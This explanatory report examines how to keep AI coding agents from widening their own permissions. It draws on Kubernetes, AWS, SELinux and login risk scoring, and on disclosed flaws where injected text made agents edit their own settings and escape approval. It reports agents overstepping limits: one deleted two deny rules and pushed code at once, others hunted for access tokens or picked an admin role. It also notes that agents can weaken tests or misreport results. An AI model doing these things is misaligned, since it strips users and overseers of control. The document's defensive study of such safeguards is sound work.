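Under this rule, an agent that runs a deployment procedure couldn't also approve changes to it or decide who may run it. The rule would also cover a test script if a controller grants network access when the script passes, because the script is then part of the procedure for granting access. An agent that can edit the script and then use the access has both roles that Clark and Wilson wanted to separate.

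Clark and Wilson's rules aren't the only way to protect business records. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used product that didn't meet those rules but protected financial transactions and enforced a sensible policy with separation of duties.

### Granting only the rights one already has

Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster, builds a restriction into the act of granting. Administrators collect permissions into roles and use a "binding" to give a role to a user or program. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can normally create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, in the part of the cluster that the role covers. If $R$ is the set of permissions in the role and $H$ is the set the user holds there, the requirement is

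$$R \subseteq H$$

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys as "Secrets". A user who can't list Secrets across the whole cluster can't create a cluster-wide role that includes this permission. The same requirement applies to binding a user to a role, because otherwise users could bind themselves to a powerful role that already exists.

Under this rule, an agent could pass some of its own permissions to a sub-agent, but it couldn't write itself a role with permissions it lacked. The rule doesn't depend on whether the sub-agent needs the permissions or whether the user wanted the agent to pass them on.

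Kubernetes makes two explicit exceptions. A user with the `escalate` permission can create roles that contain permissions they don't have, and a user with the `bind` permission can assign roles whose permissions they don't have. According to the Kubernetes security guidance, users with `escalate` can effectively raise their own privileges. Kubernetes also provides a super-user credential for granting the first permissions on a new cluster.

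An adaptive controller that widens an agent's permissions has the same problem as that first administrator. It must either hold every permission it might grant or have one of the exceptions. The `bind` exception is easier to contain because an administrator can limit it to named roles. In a Kubernetes example, a user can grant only the "admin", "edit" and "view" roles, and only in one namespace, a division of the cluster that might belong to one team. A controller could similarly have `bind` for a few roles that a person wrote in advance, so that it could choose among them but couldn't create a wider one. The agent itself shouldn't have `bind`, because the exception applies no matter who receives the role, including the agent.

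Users can also gain access without changing any roles. The standard "edit" role in Kubernetes doesn't let its holders see or modify roles, but it does let them read Secrets and run programs as any service account (an identity used by software) in the namespace. They can therefore get the access of any of those accounts. For the same reason, Kubernetes doesn't let holders of the read-only "view" role read Secrets. An agent's permissions may likewise look modest even though one of the files it can read contains another program's key. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for access tokens was trying to gain access this way.

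### Limiting the result

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, offers a control that works even if someone grants too many permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator can attach a boundary to a user or role to limit what its own policies can grant. The boundary grants no permissions itself, and AWS allows an action under those policies only if both the policies and the boundary allow it.

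In AWS's example, a user called Shirley should manage only three services, which are S3 for storage, CloudWatch for monitoring and EC2 for virtual machines. Her boundary is

$$B = \{\texttt{s3:*},\ \texttt{cloudwatch:*},\ \texttt{ec2:*}\}$$

where the asterisk stands for every operation in the service. Someone then gives her a policy that allows her to create new users:

$$P = \{\texttt{iam:CreateUser}\}$$

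The two sets have nothing in common, so $P \cap B = \varnothing$. Shirley can't create a user, and she can't use S3 either, because no policy has granted her that. If an administrator adds permission to list the contents of a storage bucket, the result is

$$\{\texttt{iam:CreateUser},\ \texttt{s3:ListBucket}\} \cap B = \{\texttt{s3:ListBucket}\}$$

This is the same calculation as Zhang and Zhang's ceiling for agents, and it works only if the person or program making the grant can't also change the boundary.

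AWS says that customers mainly use boundaries to limit the roles that developers create. In one AWS example, an administrator lets an employee create user accounts, but only if he attaches a particular boundary to each one. When he forgets, AWS refuses to create the account. His own boundary prevents him from editing the boundary policies or removing a boundary from anyone, including himself.

This employee can create a user with access to S3 even though he has none, which the usual Kubernetes rule would forbid. AWS points out that the administrator is effectively trusting him with S3 access. He can also reset passwords and create access keys for the accounts he manages. An agent that creates sub-agents under a boundary could be in a similar position. Unless the designer keeps the agent from accessing its sub-agents' credentials and outputs, the agent can effectively do whatever the boundary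 would allow a sub-agent to do.

The boundary also has gaps. Some AWS resources have their own policies listing who may use them. If such a policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, AWS allows the access even if the user's boundary doesn't mention it. In AWS's example, an employee can read a stored secret this way, but he can't reach a bucket of logs because his boundary explicitly denies access to it, and an explicit denial overrides any grant. A designer who relies on a boundary to contain an agent should therefore explicitly deny access to the most sensitive resources, since leaving them out of the boundary may not be enough.

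### When the policy engine has too many rights

A program that applies policy for many users often needs broad access, for example to look up information across the whole system or change settings that its users can't. Such a program can easily become a confused deputy.

Kyverno, a program that checks and applies policies in Kubernetes clusters, had a flaw that let users exceed their own permissions. Some users could write policies only for their own namespace, but those policies could tell Kyverno to look up information. Nirmata's *Kyverno security advisory* (2026) explains that Kyverno made these requests with its own service account, so a local policy could reach resources in other namespaces. NVD's *CVE-2026-22039 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the flaw could also allow changes outside the namespace, including new cluster-wide policies. Kyverno's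 developers fixed it in versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3.

Kubernetes' own permission checks didn't block the requests because they came from Kyverno, which had the necessary rights. A user with control over one team's policies could therefore influence the policies of the whole cluster.

The first fix was incomplete. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reported the same kind of flaw in a neighbouring Kyverno feature. The developers had added a check to one type of lookup, but another type still let a namespace's administrator read configuration data from anywhere in the cluster. Version 1.17.2 fixes this second flaw, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41068*. Hardy had a similar problem with the billing file, because checking one dangerous request at a time leaves the program with the same broad authority when the next one arrives.

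A controller for agents is likely to face the same pressure to accumulate rights, because it has to understand many tasks and approve many kinds of access. Having it look up information with the rights of the person whose task it is judging can reduce the danger. So can splitting the controller, so that the part that reads the agent's reports can't change the policy and the part that changes the policy accepts only a few predefined requests.

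### Policies written from activity logs

Writing a narrow policy by hand takes a lot of work, so people often grant too many permissions. Some tools therefore draft a policy from records of what a program has done or tried to do. If the program is an agent, it produces the evidence used to set its own permissions.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads up to 90 days of activity logs and drafts a policy from the actions a user or role took. An administrator can review the draft, edit it and use it to replace a broader policy. AWS presents this as a way to grant only the permissions a particular use requires, but a log can't show that an action was required. If an agent spent the 90 days reading customer records it didn't need, the draft could preserve that access.

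AWS doesn't state this objection, but its instructions include a review step where the administrator can add or remove permissions, and it lists several ways the logs can be misleading. The tool examines denied actions as well as successful ones, so an attempt that AWS refused might influence the draft. It can't identify individual actions on data in S3. It also leaves out the permission to pass a role to an AWS service, because the logs don't track it. The draft can therefore include permissions the agent shouldn't have and omit some that it needs.

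The risk is greater with `audit2allow`, a tool for SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux computer may do. The tool takes the actions that SELinux blocked and writes rules that might have allowed them. Any blocked attempt can therefore lead to a rule that expands permissions, whereas an administrator who uses Access Analyzer to replace a broad policy usually narrows them.

Srivastava and Walsh's manual page *audit2allow* (2010) tells administrators to make sure the newly permitted operations don't pose a security threat, and warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends. Red Hat's *Quick start to write a custom SELinux policy* similarly tells users to check each result in case the policy is too loose.

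Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* advises against using `audit2allow` as the first response to a blocked action, because the cause is often not a missing rule. For example, an administrator might move a website's files to a new directory, where they get a general-purpose label, and the web server isn't allowed to read files with that label. The correct fix is to label those files as web content. A rule that `audit2allow` generated from the blocked attempts would instead let the web server read files with the general-purpose label, including files unrelated to the website.

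Red Hat also warns that an application that requests major security privileges may be compromised, and recommends inspecting it with intrusion detection tools. The same log entry could therefore be a reason to add a permission or to investigate the program. `audit2allow` can't distinguish these cases because the log records what the program tried to do, but not why.

Suppose an administrator ran a tool like this on the logs of the coding agent with the failing test. The draft would include a request for network access because of the blocked download, and that might be reasonable. If the agent had also been blocked while searching other users' folders for access tokens, the draft would request permission to read those folders. The more boundaries an overeager agent ran into, the more permissions the tool would propose. Clark and Wilson's rule would at least require someone other than the agent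 to certify the draft, but that person would need to know the task, which the log doesn't record.

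## What happens when an agent can edit its own permission settings?

An administrator who drafts rules with `audit2allow` still has to install them. A coding agent can sometimes change its own permission rules without waiting for anyone, because many products keep them in ordinary text files, and editing text files is the agent's main job.

### Why the rules are within reach

Claude Code reads its permission rules from settings files, including one in the user's home directory and others in a `.claude` folder inside the project. As Anthropic explains, a team can keep the project's settings under version control so that every developer gets the same rules. Claude Code also adds rules itself. If a user answers a prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves a rule in the project and applies it to later sessions there.

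However, a file-editing tool treats a settings file like any other file. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules, so Claude Code will block a forbidden command even if the model attempts it. But if the agent can rewrite the rules, Claude Code no longer meets Anderson's requirement that the enforcer be tamper-proof.

Some files that contain no permission rules matter just as much, because they list programs to start automatically. Anthropic says that Claude Code's hooks and local tool servers, for example, run with the user's full access. If an agent can add a command to one of these lists, the program that reads the list becomes a confused deputy, running the command with more authority than the agent has.

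### The flaws disclosed in 2025

From August 2025, vendors and official databases disclosed flaws in several coding agents that let the agent write to a file that controlled its approvals or started programs, without the product asking the user first. A single edit could remove the approval step for all later actions. Most of the records concern prompt injection.

NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) describes how Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, asked for approval before the agent edited an existing configuration file, but not before it created a missing one. In Zed, another editor, the agent could create or change a project's configuration file and so run commands that should have needed approval, according to *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

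Injected text could get Microsoft's GitHub Copilot to change a project settings file and put itself into a mode that skipped the safety restrictions, according to CNVD's *Microsoft GitHub Copilot远程代码执行漏洞*, an entry in a Chinese vulnerability database. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes only the result, that an attacker could run code on the user's machine.

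Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, had a similar problem with its settings files. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that Kiro could edit these files without user confirmation, even in Supervised mode. The fix requires confirmation in Supervised mode but not in the more independent Autopilot mode.

Codex had a related flaw that didn't involve a settings file. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex could base its writable area on a folder that the model had named, so the agent's own output could change where it was allowed to write. The block on network access still worked. OpenAI's fix bases the writable area on the folder where the user started the session, which the model doesn't choose.

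Protections on these files have also failed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) concerns Cursor's command-line agent, which protected its configuration file in a way that failed on some file systems. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a sandbox that protected one settings file but left another unprotected if that file didn't exist at startup, much like Cursor's first flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) reports that Kiro's limits on writing to files that can trigger commands were again too weak.

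| Product | Public record | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | NVD, August 4, 2025 | Version 1.3.9 |
| Zed | INCIBE, August 11, 2025 | Version 0.197.3 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | MITRE, August 12, 2025 | Visual Studio 17.14.12 |
| Codex | NVD, September 22, 2025 | Version 0.39.0 |
| Cursor's command-line agent | INCIBE, October 3, 2025 | Written but not yet released on that date |
| Kiro | AWS, October 7, 2025 | Version 0.1.42, released August 1 |
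| Claude Code | MITRE, February 6, 2026 | Version 2.1.2 |
| Kiro | AWS, June 2, 2026 | Version 0.11 |

These records show that the changes were possible, but not that attackers made them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the Copilot and Claude Code flaws within a day of their publication and listed no exploitation of either. The same problem also arises when two agents share a computer and one can edit the other's settings.

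### An agent that lifted its own rules

*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026) describes a case that involved no attacker. Bosch wanted to review all code before it left the computer, and had asked Claude Code to block `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared server. The agent had done this by editing its own settings.

Later, Claude told Bosch to approve the uploads when prompted. No prompt appeared, because the deny rules blocked the uploads outright. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". Claude replied that it would remove two deny rules so that Bosch would get prompts. It removed them, immediately ran the upload commands for two projects, and then offered to restore the original settings.

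Bosch concedes that the message was ambiguous. It could have been a request for instructions or an order to make the change, and if it was an order, the agent did less than it was told to. The uploads are harder to defend. The agent had justified the edit by saying that Bosch would get prompts, but Bosch mentions none before the uploads ran. Agents often have to interpret vague requests, and a wrong guess about which file to edit usually does little harm, but here the agent's interpretation also determined what it was allowed to do next.

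Bosch also cites two bug reports, from November 2025 and January 2026, by users who deliberately tested the permission system. Both found that the agent could edit files despite rules that should have stopped it.

One user's account isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and the developers' own examples mostly concern other kinds of overreach. Anthropic says it documented the overeager pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with that model. Its incident log also includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, but neither agent changed its permission settings.

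Anthropic described a closer case in August 2026. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Anthropic lists this as one of three incidents that auto mode prevented internally, but gives no rate.

### Protected paths

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent not to edit its permission settings, but this works only if the agent complies. Vendors therefore add checks that run outside the model.

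Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists 10 directories and 37 individual files that get special treatment in Claude Code. They include `.claude`, the version-control folder and the scripts that a command shell runs when it starts. What happens when the agent tries to write to one of them depends mainly on the session's permission mode, which sets how much the agent may do without asking:

| Permission mode | Attempt to write to a protected path |
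|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of edits | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto mode | The classifier decides |
| Pre-approved tools only | Claude Code blocks the write |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code allows the write |

Claude Code makes this check before it consults the allow rules in the settings files, so those rules can't change these results. An agent therefore can't use one approved edit to add a rule that permits all later ones. A user can still weaken the protection by choosing the answer to the prompt that lets Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session.

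The check doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but in the manual and auto modes it only passes the decision to a person or another model. Bosch, who had just offered the agent full permission, might well have approved the edit.

Rules about file edits also miss some writes. Anthropic says its deny rules cover the agent's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a separate program that opens files itself. It recommends the sandbox for such programs.

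### Enforcement by the operating system

A sandbox restricts a running program, whatever command started it. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, every program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits. When the sandbox is on, shell commands can't write to protected paths. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox makes its configuration folder read-only, along with the `.agents` and `.git` folders. These limits hold even if the agent tries to change the files.

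The software developer Simon Willison prefers this kind of protection. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are not deterministic. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections. Fixed rules can still be wrong, and in both the Codex and Claude Code flaws the sandbox had the wrong boundary. But developers can correct such an error once for everyone, whereas a model may judge the same action differently on different occasions.

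The sandbox also has to be running. In Claude Code it is off by default, and it isn't available for commands that run directly on Windows. According to documentation from May 2026, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless a setting makes this a hard failure. The agent's own file tools run outside the sandbox, so Claude Code still needs the protected-path check for them.

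When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code also lets the agent ask to run it outside the sandbox. The request goes through the normal permission process, so the protection depends on whoever approves or denies it. A user or administrator can turn this option off, and Claude Code then ignores such requests.

### Settings that only an administrator can change

An organization can set some rules that neither the agent nor the user can override. In Claude Code, these rules go in managed settings. According to Anthropic, a deny rule there blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and no other setting can override the rule. Administrators can also use managed settings to disable auto mode or the mode that bypasses permissions.

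Codex has a counterpart called requirements, which OpenAI (2026) applies to its own staff. These requirements allow only two sandbox modes, one that lets Codex read files and one that also lets it write in the workspace. Staff can't give Codex unrestricted access, even by editing a local settings file. The requirements work like Zhang and Zhang's ceiling.

Managed limits work even if the model or the user doesn't cooperate, as long as the agent can't obtain the administrator's rights. They are less useful to someone like Bosch, who has no separate administrator. Some managed settings are also weaker than others, because a developer's own exceptions can override some of the rules an organization writes for auto mode's classifier. Anthropic describes the combination as "additive, not a hard policy boundary".

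Another approach is to ignore rules from the files an agent can most easily change. The classifier doesn't read its rules from project settings, because a downloaded repository or a build step could otherwise add exceptions. Project settings also can't make a session start in auto mode or bypass permissions. These restrictions don't depend on the model either. However, the classifier reads the settings file in the user's home directory, which is the file Bosch's agent edited.

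Claude Code can help write the classifier's part of that file. A setup command drafts a list of trusted infrastructure, based partly on the hosts, storage locations and command names in commands that Claude recently ran. The setup command never reads the user's messages, which would be the best evidence of what the user authorized. The draft could therefore list a service that the agent never needed, as could a policy generated from activity logs. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit individual entries afterwards.

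### A rule against changing one's own permissions

Auto mode has a default rule against an agent changing its own permissions, and Anthropic has added rules for related cases over time. The classifier now also blocks attempts to operate Claude Code's own interface, alter the record of a session or start another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. It also blocks Claude from approving its own proposed code changes.

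This rule relies on a second model's judgment rather than the agent's cooperation. Anthropic lists the rule against bypassing auto mode among its "soft" rules, which a user can override by describing the exact action. For example, a direct request to force-push a branch authorizes the agent to overwrite the shared history, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. By that standard, Bosch's offer of "full permission" probably wouldn't have authorized removing two particular rules, although a classifier might have decided otherwise.

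Users can also lose the rule by accident, because a custom list of soft rules replaces all the built-in ones unless it includes the marker that keeps the defaults. For stricter protection, users can start Claude Code in a restricted session, where the classifier can't approve writes to protected paths.

### Stored rules that allow almost anything

An agent has little reason to edit its settings if they already allow nearly everything. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands as of June. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which in effect allows almost any command too. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

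Users wrote or accepted these rules, but the agent still has some influence over which ones accumulate. When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code bases the saved rule on the command the agent chose to run. For example, if the agent runs `npm test`, Claude Code offers to allow that command with any arguments. Anthropic limits this by offering to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Approvals for file edits expire when the session ends.

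In auto mode, Claude Code applies stored rules before it consults the classifier, so a rule allowing every Python command would let them all skip review. To prevent this, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code when a session enters auto mode. It leaves the settings file unchanged and applies the rules again when the user switches to another mode. This suspension depends only on what a rule allows, so a broad rule that an agent managed to add would also have no effect in auto mode.

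Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic acknowledges that one can still allow a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. An optional setting suspends these rules too and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a delay each time.

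## What do risk-based login systems show about signals the subject controls?

Protecting the settings file doesn't protect the information that a policy controller relies on. An online service has a similar problem when someone logs in with a password that may be stolen. It has to decide how far to trust that person, and much of its evidence comes from the person's own computer. Researchers have measured how well these decisions work and how much worse they get when an attacker imitates the real user.

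### From a password to a risk score

A correct password is weak evidence of who is logging in, because people reuse passwords and criminals try leaked ones on many sites. A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, would stop many of these attempts, but few people turn it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021.

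Risk-based authentication asks for more proof only when a login looks unusual:

1. The user enters the password, and the service records signals such as the network address, the browser, the location and the time.
2. The service compares these signals with the account's earlier logins. It might notice a different screen size or graphics chip, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, describes.
3. It combines the comparisons into a risk score.
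4. If the score is low, the service lets the user in. If the score is higher, it issues a challenge, such as a code sent by email, or blocks the login.

A service has to choose how unusual a login must be before it prompts the user. If it challenges even slightly unusual logins, its users get a prompt every time, and if it tolerates almost anything, nobody gets a prompt, including attackers. Designers of approval prompts for agents face the same choice.

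Services rarely disclose how they compute the risk score, so *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) studied eight popular services from the outside. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) reports that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn used something comparable to a formula that researchers from LinkedIn and two universities had published.

### The score, with an example

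That formula comes from Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*. They start with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a login's signals would be in an attack and in a legitimate login:

$$\frac{p(x, u \mid A)}{p(x, u \mid L)}$$

Here $u$ is the account, $x$ is the set of signals, $A$ means an attack and $L$ means a legitimate login. If a service knew these probabilities exactly, no other test could catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. In practice it has to estimate them from sparse records, since even a legitimate user may never repeat the same combination of signals. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that the signals are independent of each other, and that attackers don't adapt their signals to the account they are attacking. This gives a score that a service can compute:

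$$g_u(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{d} p(A \mid x^k)\,\frac{p(x^k)}{p(x^k \mid u, L)}\right)\frac{p(u \mid A)}{p(u \mid L)}$$

- $x^k$ is the value of signal number $k$, such as a particular network address, and $d$ is the number of signals.
- $p(A \mid x^k)$ is the probability that a login with this value is an attack. The service can estimate it from records of past abuse.
- $p(x^k)$ is how common the value is across all logins.
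- $p(x^k \mid u, L)$ is how common it is in this user's own legitimate logins.
- $p(u \mid A)$ is the probability that an attack is aimed at this account, and $p(u \mid L)$ is the account's share of all legitimate logins.

Suppose a service uses two signals, the network and the browser, and the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Signal | $p(A \mid x^k)$ | $p(x^k)$ | $p(x^k \mid u, L)$ | Factor in the score |
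|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.0005 |
| Usual browser | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar network | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar browser | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The owner, on the usual network and browser, scores 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005. A stranger with neither scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the service allows anything below 0.001 and blocks anything above 0.1, it lets the owner in and blocks the stranger. But a stranger who copies the owner's browser scores 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 and only faces a challenge. A stranger who also connects through the owner's network gets the same score as the owner, so the service lets them in.

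The unfamiliar network has a small probability in the owner's history, because dividing by zero would make the score meaningless. Freeman and colleagues reserve some probability for values the service hasn't seen, and more for a new address if it belongs to a provider or country the service has seen before.

Freeman and colleagues consider the assumption about attackers reasonable when criminals try passwords in bulk, but it fails when an attacker has studied the victim. It would also fail for an agent, because the agent's signals come from the same task it seeks permission to continue.

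### How imitation changes the results

Freeman and colleagues tested the score on LinkedIn logins from the first half of 2015, using the previous six months as history. The score used only the network address and the user agent string, a short text the browser sends to identify itself. With the threshold set to flag 10% of legitimate logins, the best version caught 95% of the attempts in a real botnet attack. It also caught 77% of known account takeovers, all of which had got past LinkedIn's existing defences. A rule that flagged any login from a new country would have caught 99% of the botnet attempts but fewer than 7% of the takeovers.

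They also simulated attackers who knew progressively more, and repeated the test without LinkedIn's reputation scores, the source of $p(A \mid x^k)$:

| Simulated attacker | Attacks caught | Caught without reputation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the password | 100% | 99% |
| Varies addresses and browsers at random | 99% | 97% |
| Uses an address in the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Also copies the victim's browser | 74% | 19% |

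The reputation scores mattered most against the attacker who best imitated the user. They reflect abuse across the whole site, so an attacker can't improve them just by copying one user. Without them, the service relied mostly on signals the attacker had copied.

Wiefling and colleagues measured the burden on legitimate users. Their 2021 study followed 780 medical students through 9,555 logins to a learning website over almost two years. With the threshold set to block 99.47% of simulated attackers who imitated users' locations and browsers, a typical student with 12 past logins had faced a challenge once every six logins. Blocking 99% reduced this to once every 12. A simpler method, which only counted exact matches, was harder to tune because a tiny change in its threshold cut the share of attacks blocked from 98.29% to 74.74%.

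The 2022 study covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. Three of its attackers were simulations based on failed logins from known attack addresses. The fourth consisted of 87 real account takeovers, which Wiefling and colleagues replayed against the system. These are the results for users with 12 past logins:

| Attacker | Attacks blocked | Median logins per challenge |
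|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the victim | 99% | 6 |
| Knows the country | 99% | 4 |
| Knows the location, device and browser | 99% | 4 |
| Real takeovers | 78% | 6 |
| Real takeovers | 90% | 1 |

To block 90% of the real takeovers, the service would have had to challenge a typical user at every login, which would defeat the purpose of a risk score. These percentages are rough because there were only 87 cases, but the simulated attackers were clearly much easier to stop.

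Most attackers who targeted Telenor accounts made little effort to imitate their victims. Of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified, 97% came from outside the victim's country. A system can therefore stop most attacks while doing poorly against the few attackers who imitate carefully. An agent wouldn't need to imitate the user, because it already works on the user's computer with the user's access.

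### Signals that are hard to fake

The student study recorded 247 signals and tested which ones were useful. Only the network address was good enough on its own. Seven others were useful alongside it, including the internet provider, the time of day and the round-trip time (how long the user's device takes to answer the server). The server measures all of these itself. Another 27 signals passed the tests, but most come from the browser, and an attacker's browser can report false values.

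Some of the browser signals looked more useful than the ones the server measured. On the study's measure of how well a signal separates attackers from users, the user agent string scored 10.33, while the best version of round-trip time scored 1.75. But the simulated attackers took their values from users other than the victim, so they could match the victim's browser only by chance. A test like this can't show how useful a signal will be once attackers know it matters.

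In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues examined 16 popular services that might rely on browser fingerprints, sets of device and browser details that help recognize a returning user. By imitating the victim's fingerprint, they avoided having to give a second proof of identity at ten of them, including a bank. The attack failed only against some of the services that also required a network address the victim had used before.

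Criminals steal and sell these signals. In *Rods with Laser Beams*, Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, and found that more than one in four used some form of fingerprinting. Some pages do this to hide from security scanners, but stolen fingerprints also sell for up to $200 per user, compared with an average of about $15 for stolen login details.

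An attacker can influence even signals that the server measures, for example by choosing a different network or waiting for a different time of day. Freeman and colleagues therefore classify signals by how hard they are to imitate. Changing the user agent string takes almost no effort, while connecting from the right provider takes more. Round-trip time is harder still to fake, because only a device near the server can answer quickly. Wiefling and colleagues estimate that faking it would require access to a device in the victim's area.

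The same question is useful for agents. If an agent writes that the tests passed, the controller has only the agent's report. If the controller runs the tests itself, it observes the result, and the agent can't mislead it with a false report. But if the agent wrote the tests, it can easily weaken one, and the observed result is then about as easy to fake as a browser's user agent string.

### Systems that learn from what they accept

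Freeman and colleagues' system adds each successful login to the account's history, so accepting an attacker's login once can make it more likely to accept the next one. Suppose the stranger with the copied browser passes the challenge once, and that login becomes one of 20 in the owner's history. For the stranger's network, $p(x^k \mid u, L)$ rises from 0.001 to 0.05, and the factor falls from 2 to 0.04. The stranger's next login scores 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004, which is low enough to avoid a challenge.

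Freeman and colleagues thought it would be very hard for attackers to manipulate the login history, and left the problem for later work. Researchers have studied the problem in more detail in biometric systems, which recognize people by physical traits such as their faces.

A face recognition system compares each new image with a template, a stored set of samples from the user. People grow beards, get older and change their glasses, so some systems add newly accepted samples to the template. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) shows that an impostor can exploit these updates to shift the template gradually until it accepts the impostor as well as the user. Attackers who knew which recognition model the system used succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add a sample, compared with about 15% for those who didn't. The error rates for everyone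 else hardly changed, so the owner would have little reason to suspect an attack.

The template can drift even when it is well protected. Lovisotto and colleagues note that phones may keep it in secure hardware, where an attacker can't modify it directly. But the update procedure has permission to modify the template, so an attacker can use the procedure as a confused deputy.

One defence is to require separate proof of identity before each update. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, asks for a PIN or password first. This stops an impostor who can present only a face, but it's less convenient than updating automatically.

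Other defences look for suspicious changes. A system can reject a series of updates that moves the template too far too quickly, but an honest user who grows a beard may move it in the same way. It can also check whether it rejects the real user more often than before, but Lovisotto and colleagues' attack barely affected how often this happened.

They proposed checking the direction of the changes instead. Let $c$ be the centre of the user's stored samples, and let $s$ and $t$ be two samples added one after the other, all represented as lists of numbers. The two updates have the directions $a = c - s$ and $b = c - t$, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

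$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means both updates point the same way. Hostile updates tend to do this because they all have to move the template towards one person, while legitimate updates vary more. The check caught over 99% of attacks by the time the second sample was added, and the system could then remove the suspect samples.

The detector also flagged some honest updates. When it was set to wrongly flag honest updates at the same rate as it missed hostile ones, that rate was 5% to 8% overall, depending on the recognition model, but 11% to 15% when users wore glasses. The hostile samples in the test were not designed to evade this detector, so a more careful attacker might do better.

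Many of these systems use the same threshold to accept a sample and to learn from it. This is risky because wrongly accepting someone once does limited damage, but learning from the mistake affects later decisions. A controller for agents could separate the two by allowing an action without treating it as a precedent. The same concern applies to policies generated from logs and to permissions earned by past behaviour, because both use an agent's past actions to decide what it may do.

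Learning from rejected attempts can also make a risk score less accurate. When Wiefling and colleagues added data from failed logins at Telenor, the score became worse at telling users from attackers. The attackers had probably chosen popular browsers, which made ordinary users of those browsers look suspicious.

### Official guidance on risk signals

In *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4), the US standards agency NIST defines three levels of login assurance based on authenticators, such as passwords and security keys (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). The lowest level requires one authentication factor and the middle level two. The highest also requires two, including a cryptographic key that the user can't export. Since each level depends on what the user can prove, a familiar browser or location can't raise a login to a higher one.

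Services can use risk signals alongside these requirements. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2025 edition describes the use of fraud indicators and adds guidelines for session monitoring, which continues after the user logs in. In *NIST SP 800-63B-4 Introduces “Session Monitoring”*, TypingDNA, which sells a monitoring product, lists typing rhythm, device traits and location among the signals. If these signals suggest a problem, the service can end the session, ask the user to authenticate again or notify its support staff.

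All of these responses either restrict the user or add scrutiny. By contrast, the services that Lin and colleagues got past let users skip the second proof when they logged in from a familiar device, so a copied signal could replace that proof. A permission system for agents could follow the safer arrangement by letting signals the agent can influence narrow its permissions or trigger a review, while still requiring the kind of outside evidence that Zhang and Zhang call for before expanding them.

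NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) extends this kind of checking to each request for access to an organization's resources. A policy engine uses a "trust algorithm" to decide on the request, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) lists the requester's identity and role, the health of the device and the sensitivity of the resource among the things to check. The algorithm can also use the device's operating system version and installed updates, according to yappeekaboo's Korean translation, *NIST Special Publication 800-207*.

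The algorithm can weight these inputs differently and require a minimum score. It can evaluate each request alone or also consider the user's recent activity. SecurityWeek explains that evaluating requests alone is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the user's allowed role. Considering recent activity makes unusual patterns easier to detect.

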